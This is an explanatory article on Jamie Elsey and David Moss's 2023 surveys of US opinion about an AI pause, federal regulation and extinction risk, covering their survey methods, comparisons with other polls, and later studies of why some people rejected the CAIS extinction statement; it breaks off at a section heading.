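# Jamie Elsey's surveys of US public opinion on AI risk, regulation and a pause

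## Who Jamie Elsey is and how the polls were made

Jamie Elsey is a survey researcher at Rethink Priorities, a US non-profit think tank whose subjects include animal welfare, global health and artificial intelligence. In April and June 2023, Elsey and a colleague, David Moss, polled American adults about AI. They asked about a pause (a temporary halt to some kinds of AI development), federal regulation, and the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities has since tracked related attitudes in a larger repeated survey called Pulse. Elsey and Moss thought the topic was probably new to most of their 2023 respondents, so the results depend more than usual on how the questions were worded and who answered them.

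Elsey came to polling from clinical psychology. His doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Fighting against fear* (2020), was about treatments for anxiety and trauma that work by changing emotional memories. According to his Rethink Priorities staff biography, he also helped develop tools for statistical inference before joining the think tank. Rethink Priorities listed him as a Senior Behavioral Scientist in March 2025, and its April 2026 staff page lists him as a Senior Research Advisor and Moss as Principal Research Director.

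The main source for the first poll is *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), which Elsey wrote with Moss. The two designed the questions with their colleague Will McAuliffe. Elsey alone ran the statistical analysis and drew the charts, and he did the same for the June poll.

Rethink Priorities ran and paid for both polls. It takes no money from candidates or parties, but it does work on AI risk, and AI Impacts, a research group that has compared AI polls, warns that it may have an agenda. Any agenda is hard to see in the April questions. Elsey and Moss chose a wording that produced less support for a pause than earlier polls had found, and they listed the public's low level of worry about AI among their main findings. The June poll gives a more concrete reason for caution. Writing under their forum usernames, Jamie E and David_Moss (2023) disclosed in *US public perception of CAIS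 statement and the risk of extinction* that they had kept back three other AI questions for private analysis, so readers can't tell whether the published answers give a fair picture of the whole poll.

### The open letter and YouGov's polls

The first poll was a response to other people's polls, which were prompted by an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to begin a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, according to Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

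Within days, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov's description of the pause was much vaguer than the letter's, which set a threshold at GPT-4. 69% of respondents supported the pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat) and 13% opposed it.

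The wording cites a thousand important people in favor of a pause but no critics. After noting criticism in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the pause question: the original, a plain version with no arguments, and a version that added a reply from critics of the letter.

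| YouGov poll and wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April, letter and signatories | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April, letter and signatories | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April, plain question | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April, letter plus critics | 60% | 20% |

These figures come from YouGov's article. Elsey and Moss give 58% for the plain question, as does AI Impacts, but the difference doesn't matter.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. But only about 333 people answered each version, and chance alone can produce a gap of about seven points between two groups of that size. The test therefore could not have distinguished a real effect of three or four points from chance.

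The bigger change is between the first two rows of the table, where the wording is the same. Support fell by eight points in about a week, which is more than chance easily explains. Between the two polls, YouGov changed the order of the questions so that respondents considered AI as a cause of human extinction before they were asked about the pause, but that would probably raise support, if anything. The letter was also no longer fresh news, and the second poll covered only citizens. We can't separate these explanations using the data, but the fall does show that 69% was a poor figure to treat as settled.

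Elsey and Moss also worried about demand effects, where respondents give the answer the questioner seems to want. Even YouGov's balanced version identified a thousand leaders by profession but called their opponents only "critics". Elsey and Moss instead wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders". With that wording, they estimated support at 51%.

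They objected on different grounds to a second YouGov question, which asked people how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In the first poll, YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But "concerned" could mean that respondents think extinction is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that the thought of it makes them anxious. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny could reasonably answer "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible.

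YouGov's second poll offers some support for this objection. Before mentioning any cause, it asked about extinction in general, and 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. If people were reporting probabilities, the general figure would be at least as high as the other two, because it covers every cause. YouGov's explanation was that people are readier to say they are concerned when a question mentions a specific cause. Instead of the single question, Elsey and Moss asked separately how much people worry about AI in daily life and how likely they think extinction is within a stated number of years.

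### From Prolific to the whole population

Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for money. This is an opt-in sample because respondents chose to join the platform, whereas pollsters select a probability sample at random from the population. Before entering the survey, members saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", so an interest in AI could not have led them to take part. The April poll paid £0.75 for about five minutes and the June poll £0.60 for about four, both equivalent to £9 an hour. Any adult US resident on the platform could take part. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for age, sex or anything else and relied on statistical adjustment to balance the sample.

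Two attention checks, one near the start and one near the end, sat among ordinary demographic questions to catch people who were clicking without reading. In April 2,523 people entered the survey and 2,444 of them gave consent, answered the questions and passed both checks. In June the numbers were 2,503 and 2,407. (The date of the April fieldwork is slightly uncertain. The PDF report has 14 April throughout, while the version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum has 14 April in the summary and 21 April in the methods.)

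Prolific's members are not a miniature of the United States. To get from their answers to an estimate for all adults, Elsey used multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. The second half of the name is the easier half to understand. Divide the population into groups, predict the answer in each group, and average the predictions according to the true size of the groups:

$$\text{population estimate} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

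Here $N_j$ is the number of people in group $j$ and $\theta_j$ is the predicted share of that group who, say, support a pause. The manual for the statistical program Stan gives the same formula.

As an invented example, suppose a sample is 70% younger people and 30% older people, and that 45% of the younger people and 60% of the older people support a pause. The raw result is 0.70 × 45 + 0.30 × 60 = 49.5%. If the population is actually 45% younger and 55% older, the correction weights the two groups by those shares, which gives 0.45 × 45 + 0.55 × 60 = 53.25%.

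Elsey's model used state, region, age, education, household income, sex, race and party, along with the state's Republican vote share in 2020. It also allowed the effect of education to vary with age and that of race to vary with sex. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, five age brackets and five levels of education alone make 2,550 combinations, which is more than the number of respondents. Most combinations would contain one person or nobody, too few for a useful average. The multilevel regression instead estimates how each characteristic is related to the answer across the whole sample, and pulls the estimates for categories with few respondents towards the overall pattern. The model can then predict an answer for, say, older women graduates in Wyoming even if the sample contains none.

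The group sizes came from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, which has no data on party, so Elsey estimated party from Harvard's 2020 Cooperative Election Study. He used a separate regression on that study to predict how people with a given set of characteristics divide between the parties, then split each census group accordingly. If half of a group of 10,000 people were predicted to be Democrats, he counted 5,000 of them as Democrats. One weakness is that the party figures were more than two years old by April 2023. This hardly matters for the pause, since Elsey and Moss found no party difference in support for it. It could matter a little more for federal regulation, which Democrats supported more strongly.

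Elsey's analysis was Bayesian, so it produced a probability distribution over the possible values of each estimate. The reports give the average of that distribution and its 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability. Many polls report a single margin of error, such as plus or minus three points, but the width of these intervals varies with the question and the group. The distribution also includes the uncertainty about party from the second survey.

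To compare the June answers about worry with those from April, Elsey used a measure called Probability of Superiority. Pair every answer in one group with every answer in the other, then count:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{\text{pairs where A is higher} + 0.5 \times \text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} \times 100\%$$

In another invented example, two people in June answer "a little" and "a fair amount", and two people in April both answer "a little". Of the four possible pairs, the June answer is higher in two and tied in two. Counting each tie as half gives (2 + 1) / 4, or 75%. A result of 50% means no difference. The actual figure for June against April was 52%, with an interval that included 50%.

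### What weighting cannot correct

MRP makes the sample resemble the country in age, income, party and other traits. It relies on the assumption that, within each of those groups, people on Prolific answer like people who aren't on it. In the invented example, suppose 60% of older people on Prolific support a pause, but only 50% of older people in general do. True support is then 0.45 × 45 + 0.55 × 50 = 47.75%. The raw figure of 49.5% is less than two points too high, but the corrected figure of 53.25% is five and a half points too high, because the correction gave more weight to the unrepresentative group. The interval around the corrected figure wouldn't reflect this error, since it measures uncertainty within the model and takes the assumption for granted.

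Elsey and Moss acknowledged that no method can correct every bias of this kind, but they did test whether their online polls were biased by missing people who are seldom online. They asked respondents how often they used the internet and built a second set of weights that included the answer, which MRP could not take into account. The results barely changed. Where infrequent users differed from others, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so any bias from missing them would have understated concern.

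Online polls can't reach people who are never online, about 7% of adults according to 2021 figures from the Pew Research Center, but we can calculate how much their absence could matter. Assuming the 51% support for a pause is correct for the other 93%, national support would be 47.4% (0.93 × 51) if every offline adult opposed a pause and 54.4% if every one supported it. Both extremes are implausible, and even the lower figure is far above the 25% of respondents who were opposed.

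The limit is tight only because few adults are offline. The great majority of adults use the internet but have never joined a survey platform, so no comparable limit exists for them. If their answers differed by ten points from those of Prolific members of the same age, education and party, the national estimate would be wrong by nearly ten points.

People who do paid tasks online may differ from the rest of the public in, for example, their familiarity with AI. They may well have tried AI tools sooner, and the model did not adjust for this. In YouGov's second poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Some of that gap must reflect age, which MRP does adjust for, since younger people were also much more concerned. Any remaining difference would bias the estimates.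 The direction of the bias is harder to guess for the pause, because frequent users were at least as likely as other people to support one, but also more likely to oppose it and much less likely to be unsure.

Elsey's poll and YouGov's used different questions and weighting, so their agreement is decent evidence that neither the questions nor the weighting produced the majority for a pause. But both polls drew respondents from opt-in panels, and a trait shared by people who join panels would push both results the same way.

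Attention checks can show that a respondent has read the question, but someone who reads carefully can still make up an opinion on the spot. Elsey and Moss called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and began a set of qualitative studies to find out how people actually thought about AI. Checks of this sort also wouldn't catch a respondent who pasted the questions into a chatbot, because chatbots follow written instructions well. ChatGPT was less than five months old when the April poll ran, so this is probably a smaller problem for the 2023 results than for online polls taken since.

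## April 2023: a pause, federal regulation and the chance of extinction

Elsey and Moss published the results of the April poll on 22 May 2023. From 2,444 responses, they estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% would oppose one, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. A larger majority, 70%, wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. Most people, however, worried little or not at all about AI. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and more people expected good from it than harm.

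### The majority for a pause

The closest match to this pause question is the YouGov version that also quoted the letter's critics, who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov reported 60% support and 20% opposition for that version (Elsey and Moss quote 60% and 21%), so about three-quarters of the people who took a side were in favor. In Elsey and Moss's poll, 76% took a side and 51% were in favor, so the equivalent share was 67%.

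Two differences from YouGov's question could have lowered support in Elsey and Moss's survey. Elsey and Moss described the two sides more evenly, as "some" technology leaders and "other technology leaders". They also offered a neutral answer, while YouGov's respondents could only support a pause, oppose it or say they weren't sure.

Softer wording should move some people from support to opposition. A neutral answer should reduce both, because people with mild views on either side can choose it. Opposition was four or five points higher in Elsey and Moss's poll, which suggests that the wording mattered.

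An older pair of surveys also suggests that a neutral answer draws about equally from supporters and opponents, though their questions weren't identical. *General attitudes toward AI*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 28% chose neither and 10% were unsure. The polling company Morning Consult had earlier found 51% in favor of continuing AI research and 31% against, which left far fewer people who took neither side. Among those who took a side, 65% were supporters in GovAI's survey and 62% in Morning Consult's.

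On the other hand, adding the critics in YouGov's own wording test, a bigger edit than replacing "more than 1,000" with "some", lowered support by only one point. We can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the answer options by comparing the two polls, because both changed, as did the panel and the weighting. Chance could also explain the extra opposition, since only about 333 people answered YouGov's two-sided version, but it is unlikely to explain the whole nine-point fall in support. To separate the two effects, Elsey and Moss would have had to offer the neutral answer to a random half of their respondents.

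Even the lower figure leaves two supporters for every opponent, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined.

### Regulation and the disagreement with Monmouth

Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in a similar way to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. Of those surveyed, 70% said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know. A poll by Harris and MITRE, a non-profit research organization, had found 82% in favor of government regulation in November 2022, but that is a much broader category than regulation by an agency that can withhold approval.

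Monmouth University (2023) had used almost the same FDA comparison in January and found only 55% in favor and 41% opposed. Its interviewers telephoned 805 adults, mostly by dialing random numbers. The margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the 15-point gap in support between the two surveys.

Monmouth asked whether people would "favor or oppose" such an agency, which presents both answers as normal. Elsey and Moss's question, as recorded in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), began "Do you think AI should be regulated by a federal agency" and put the FDA comparison in brackets. This wording may have raised the 70%, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and others may have answered the first half without reading the brackets.

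Events between January and April may also have raised support, but the open letter can't be the whole explanation. AI Impacts lists an online poll by the research company Public First, dated 19 March, before the letter appeared. In it, 50% thought a new FDA-like agency for AI was a good idea and 23% a bad one. Among those who took a side, that is 68% support, compared with 57% in Monmouth's poll and 77% in Elsey and Moss's.

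Both online polls found more support than the telephone poll. This may be because older people who join survey websites think more like the young, a bias that MRP can't remove. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favored the agency, compared with just under half of older adults. All three polls found more people for an agency than against it, but the level of support is much less certain, and 70% is probably towards the top of the plausible range.

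The survey's results differed from earlier polls far more on a question about the overall effects of AI. Elsey and Moss called this the biggest such departure they had seen in their AI questions.

| Poll | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Reports, 1987 | 20% | 29% | 39% |
| Monmouth, April 2015 | 11% | 43% | 42% |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 9% | 46% | 41% |
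| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 48% | 19% | 31% |

One possible explanation is the difference in answer options. Monmouth offered the three in the table, while Elsey and Moss let people say whether they expected more or much more of either good or harm. Someone who leaned slightly towards good might choose "about equal" from Monmouth's list and a mild positive answer from the longer one. People who leaned slightly towards harm would also leave the middle, so the share expecting harm should have risen too, but it was ten points lower. Even if everyone who left the middle had moved to the positive side, Monmouth's 9% would have become 36%, still twelve points below Elsey and Moss's figure.

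Another possible explanation is Monmouth's description of AI. Its interviewers spoke of "computers being able to think for themselves" and then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" computers with AI. This wording invites people to picture a future machine, perhaps a hostile one, instead of a chatbot or a spam filter. If this is right, a plainer description should make some pessimists more optimistic, as the table shows. Answers about an imaginary machine should also change little as real products improve. They barely changed between 2015 and 2023, although the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 35%.

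A third possibility is that people on Prolific like AI more than other Americans do. If so, Elsey and Moss's result should be unusually positive even compared with polls that never mentioned thinking machines, and it was. AI Impacts lists a June 2023 YouGov poll in which 29% expected AI to affect society positively, 35% negatively and 25% neither way. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so a liking for AI can't be common to all such panels. In a Fox News telephone poll in late April, 38% thought AI was good for society and 46% thought it was bad.

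Monmouth's 9% therefore looks unusually low, and the 48% unusually high. The description and the answer options probably explain much of the gap. Still, the finding that optimists outnumbered pessimists is the weakest of the April findings, because the other polls that spring give it little support.

### How likely people thought extinction was

YouGov had found that 17% of adult citizens thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 27% somewhat likely. YouGov's question had no time limit, whereas Elsey and Moss asked about the next 10 years and the next 50. They found that 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely".

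The deadline is probably only one reason these figures are lower. Elsey and Moss also offered the answer "only slightly likely", which suits someone who thinks the chance is 1% or 2%. In YouGov's poll, the closest option for that person may have been "somewhat likely".

People may also misreport their views, either denying a real fear to avoid seeming unhinged or claiming a false one to avoid seeming naive. Someone embarrassed by a belief can still say honestly how common they think it is, so Elsey and Moss checked for this by asking respondents to guess what share of the US population thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years.

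Respondents chose from ranges such as 0–10%, and 64% chose one of the two lowest, which together cover 0–20%. To get exact percentages, Elsey fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 100%. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves.

If these guesses reflect people's real views better than the direct answers do, people slightly understated their own belief in extinction. Elsey and Moss mention this possibility but don't insist on it, since respondents may just have overestimated how many others hold that belief. Arithmetic supports the second explanation, because when the true figure is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but as much as 91 points too high, so careless guesses raise the average. The median is less affected by such guesses, and it was only four points above the direct figure. Widespread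 concealment would probably have produced a larger gap.

Belief in extinction declined with age. YouGov found a similar pattern, with 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. But Monmouth found the reverse. In its poll, 46% of adults under 35 and 61% of those aged 55 and over were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the human race. The difference may come from Monmouth's reference to machines that think for themselves, which could alarm older people more. Older people who join online panels may also differ from those who answer the telephone.

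### Likelihood, worry and first choices

Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. In the more detailed figures listed by AI Impacts, 44% worried "only a little bit", 27% not at all, 21% a fair amount, 7% a lot and 1% nearly all the time.

This is a question about salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting. Elsey and Moss's figures suggest that when a poll finds nearly half the public concerned about AI ending the human race, many of those people become concerned when the pollster raises the subject and then go back to other things. The poll may therefore not mean that tens of millions of people are regularly anxious about AI. Someone can believe that AI may well destroy humanity by 2073 and still spend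 their time worrying about other things, such as rent.

The worry question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so worry about extinction must have been rarer. Elsey and Moss acknowledged that they had no figures for how much people worried about anything else, so the 28% who worried at least a fair amount could be low for a national issue or quite high for a new technology. The survey was also early, and daily worry had risen by 2025, according to *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*.

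AI also came last when Elsey and Moss asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose it, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Climate change came second and an asteroid impact third. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change, and Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. Among Democrats, 3% chose AI, compared with 6% of Republicans. In the comments under its forum post, Rethink Priorities suggested that some people might have picked what their political side is supposed to fear, without thinking hard about which threat was most likely.

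The same discussion covered a problem with the format. When people can choose only one threat, the results don't show a very common second choice. Suppose six out of ten people rank nuclear war first and climate change last, the other four rank climate change first, and all ten rank AI second. AI would score 0%, yet its average rank would be better than that of climate change.

YouGov had people rate each cause separately, and a much larger share, 44%, thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine causes for concern, ahead of asteroids but well behind nuclear weapons. So the 4% shows that few people considered AI the greatest threat to human survival, but it doesn't measure how many considered it a serious one.

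### Who supported a pause

The clearest difference was between men and women. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Women were also more supportive of regulation and more negative about AI's overall effects. The oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause.

Elsey and Moss suggested two possible reasons why Democrats were more supportive than others of regulation but not of a pause. People might have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, which needn't involve the government, or some might have objected to the FDA model in particular. The first suggestion is reasonable, because the letter asked laboratories to stop and called on governments to step in only if they didn't.

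Support for a pause didn't depend on expecting AI to surpass people. Sixty-seven percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans, including 10% who said it already was. Women and older people were more skeptical than men and younger people that AI would surpass humans, but more supportive of a pause. Older people were also the least inclined to think extinction likely.

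Elsey put the answers about AI into a single regression with age, sex, party and other traits to find out which beliefs went with individuals' support for a pause. He then varied one belief at a time, holding the other AI answers at their median. Support rose with worry, with expecting more harm, and with thinking extinction likely within 50 years. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. These results are compatible with the pattern by age because the regression compares people who are alike in age and the other traits. An older person who expects extinction is more likely to want a pause than an older person who doesn't, even though older people are less likely to expect it.

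Only the expectation of good or harm was reliably linked to support for regulation. The links with worry and extinction were in the same direction but weren't robust. Expecting more harm than good was also more closely tied to daily worry than expecting extinction was. Elsey and Moss thought that losing a job might be easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people might dwell on it more because they could do something to prepare. Another explanation they offered was that answers to the question about good and harm reflect everything a person likes or dislikes about AI, and so predict worry better than any single fear does. None of these links shows that one belief causes another, since someone who already dislikes AI companies might support a pause and expect harm for that reason.

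### Pseudo-opinions

Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary, partly because some of the answers might be pseudo-opinions. Researchers have tested for these by asking about policies that don't exist. According to *Fictitious issues revisited*, a significant minority of the British public will evaluate such a policy, and people who say they are interested in politics are more likely to do so. Therefore, although only 4% answered "don't know" about the pause, this doesn't prove that people had considered a pause before.

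If people make up an opinion when asked, their answers should change easily with the wording, as they did on the question about good and harm. Answers on a pause and on regulation were more stable, with more support than opposition under every wording, but this could reflect a general liking for caution more than a view on either policy. In a preliminary GovAI survey of US and European adults, which AI Impacts lists under February 2023, 91% agreed that AI needs careful management. People who agree with that will probably also say yes to a pause or an agency without having weighed the downsides of either.

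Elsey and Moss still thought the public would be broadly receptive to well-designed regulation and to efforts to stop companies racing each other. They doubted that "more extreme stances" would have much mass appeal, because people expected substantial good from AI, but added that campaigns and events could change this. They didn't say which stances they meant, and they asked about no policy that went further than a pause or an FDA-like agency. Their doubt also rests partly on their least secure figure, the 48% who expected more good than harm. Public First's March poll is better evidence for it, since 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

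## June 2023: the extinction statement and why some people rejected it

On 30 May 2023, eight days after Elsey and Moss published their April results, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The notable signatories listed in CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously.

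Unlike the March open letter, the CAIS statement calls for no particular action. Elsey and Moss surveyed the US public about it on 2 and 3 June and analyzed the answers of 2,407 adults. Each respondent rated the statement twice, once for agreement and once for support. Elsey and Moss varied which rating came first and whether the answer options ran from positive to negative or the reverse, so that neither order could bias the overall result.

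| Rating of the CAIS statement | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

About the same share of people supported the statement as agreed with it. The share who opposed it was four points lower than the share who disagreed, and the neutral share was six points higher when people were asked about support, so some people who thought the statement was wrong apparently didn't mind if others acted on it.

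Considered agreement could be lower than 59%, because some respondents may still have agreed out of habit and the statement gives only one side. Other surveys that used the same sentence got quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Age may partly explain the difference. In the June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although a majority of every age group supported the statement. Kestin and Soares also surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed with the sentence before the talk began.

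Jamie E and David_Moss cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would make AI as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. Conversely, someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than nuclear war can still want the government to test new models. People could also agree with the statement without being very anxious about AI, since 68% worried about it only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

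### The chance of extinction by 2100

In April, respondents had described the likelihood of extinction in words. In June, Elsey and Moss asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15%, and the mean was 26%. Using an additional model, Elsey estimated that 13% of people would answer exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%.

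These figures are so far apart because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 93%. The most common answer is 1%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 15%. The mean is 26%, although six of the ten people gave a lower figure. If the last two people had each answered 40% instead, the mean would be 18.7% and the median would still be 15%.

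The median best shows what a person in the middle of the public would answer, and the 13% is the share of people who rule extinction out. The mean is useful for combining everyone's answers into one forecast, but it describes a typical American poorly. The most common answer matters to anyone who plans to speak to the public about extinction, because many listeners will start out thinking it very unlikely. Elsey and Moss recommended that reports show the whole distribution.

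Mixing means and medians can distort comparisons between the public and experts. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The public's mean is five times the researchers' median, but the ratio is three between the two medians and only 1.6 between the two means. Even these last two ratios are rough, since the researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline.

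Elsey and Moss doubted that respondents fully understood the probabilities they gave, and expected the answers to be very sensitive to the form of the question. Their own polls give some support to this. In April, an estimated 66% called extinction "not at all likely" over a shorter period. In June, only 13% put the chance at zero, and about 30% put it at 4% or less. June's longer period explains some of the change, but probably not all of it. People may use "not at all likely" for a chance of 5 or 10%, or a scale from 0 to 100 may lead them to pick a higher number than they would otherwise have thought of.

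A Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates provides a much more extreme example. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The institute then asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, after giving them examples such as the lifetime risk of death by lightning, 1 in 300,000. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have caused much of the drop, because some of them described very rare events. Even so, people with a settled estimate would not have moved so far. The 15% in the June poll is better evidence that many Americans don't dismiss extinction than of how likely they think it is.

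### Why people disagreed

The June ratings showed how many people rejected the CAIS statement but not why. Moss and Sleegers (2023) addressed that question in August in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Elsey was not an author. Moss wrote the text, Sleegers drew the charts, and Lance Bush sorted the comments by theme before Moss checked them.

They recruited 1,101 people through Prolific, none of whom had taken part in the earlier AI surveys, and asked them to rate the statement and briefly explain their answer. They then coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed. They could assign a comment to several themes, but only to those the respondent had stated outright. For instance, they would not count "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial of extinction, even though it seems to imply one.

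| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Moss and Sleegers did not weight these figures to match the population. The figures are also percentages of the people who disagreed, which some later users of the study missed. Only about 7% of the whole sample both disagreed and gave as a reason that AI would not cause extinction. The number who doubted extinction was probably larger, since some doubters may have given another reason for disagreeing and others may have agreed with the statement anyway.

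Many of the comments about other priorities were objections to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which isn't in the statement. Several of these people added that AI deserved some attention, so they disagreed about how high it should rank. Moss and Sleegers pointed out that the word "alongside" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs to the same broad class of dangers, or only that it should be somewhere on governments' list of priorities. A person might reject the first claim and accept the last.

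Respondents who said that AI was not a threat yet often treated this as reason enough not to make it a priority. One had written a school or college paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and said it still hadn't happened. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Moss and Sleegers observed that the conclusion also depends on assuming that AI won't become dangerous soon and that there will be time to respond if it does. Few respondents stated these assumptions, though they may well have held both.

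Those who expected humans to stay in control mostly reasoned that a program does only what its programmers tell it to do. A few expected regulation to keep AI safe, which is closer to an argument for acting on the risk than against it. Among those who commented on AI's benefits, some denied any threat, while others wanted AI controlled but disliked the gloom.

Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0027). If young adults put climate change first, the gap would help to explain why they were the least favorable to the statement in June. But Moss and Sleegers thought of this explanation only after seeing the result, and called for a larger study to confirm it. The median age of the group was 30, so the "older" half included many people in their thirties. Denial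 of extinction was more common in the older half (28.4%) than in the younger half (19.1%), but with a p-value of 0.048 and many comparisons in the same analysis, that difference could easily be chance.

A more basic problem with asking people for their reasons is that they may not know why they disagree, and may produce a sensible-sounding explanation when a researcher asks for one. They may also have several reasons and write down only the first. In either case, an advocate who answered the stated objection might not change anyone's mind. In the comments under the post, readers argued about whether CAIS should have included climate change in its list. One thought that omitting it put off people on the left, and another that including it would lose people on the right without satisfying the left. Moss replied that nobody knew the size of the effect, or even its direction.

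### Does the word "extinction" put people off?

Moss and Sleegers cautiously offered two hypotheses based on the comments. Comparisons with nuclear war might provoke a backlash, and "extinction" might be less persuasive than a reference to severe harm, because many people find extinction implausible. They suggested experiments to test both.

The closest test so far is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing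 a petition, so each person saw each message three or four times. This method, called MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

Jobs ranked first on average, and children also scored high. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

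This fits the suspicion that extinction is a weak theme, but it doesn't test the word "extinction", because messages about jobs and extinction differ in subject as well as vocabulary. To isolate the word, a researcher would have to show one random group the CAIS statement and another the same statement with "severe harm" in place of "extinction". A similar pair, with and without nuclear war, would test the effect of that comparison. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

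MaxDiff scores are also relative. A message that moved one person in five to sign a petition would still come last if all the others moved one in three. So existential risk could come last without putting anyone off, and the result is compatible with 59% agreeing with the CAIS statement. People can accept that a danger deserves priority and still be more willing to act on something else. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an extreme case from a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of that group left AI out of their two most important issues.

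Trippenbach and colleagues had a political use in mind for their findings. They take extinction from AI seriously and want the public to demand policies against it. They plan to win support through worries about jobs and children, then extend the resulting rules to catastrophic risks, and they present their message test as validation for this plan. But they also had good reason to want an accurate answer, since a campaign built on the wrong theme would fail, and their result was unwelcome to allies who prefer to talk about extinction directly.

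### Asking without a list

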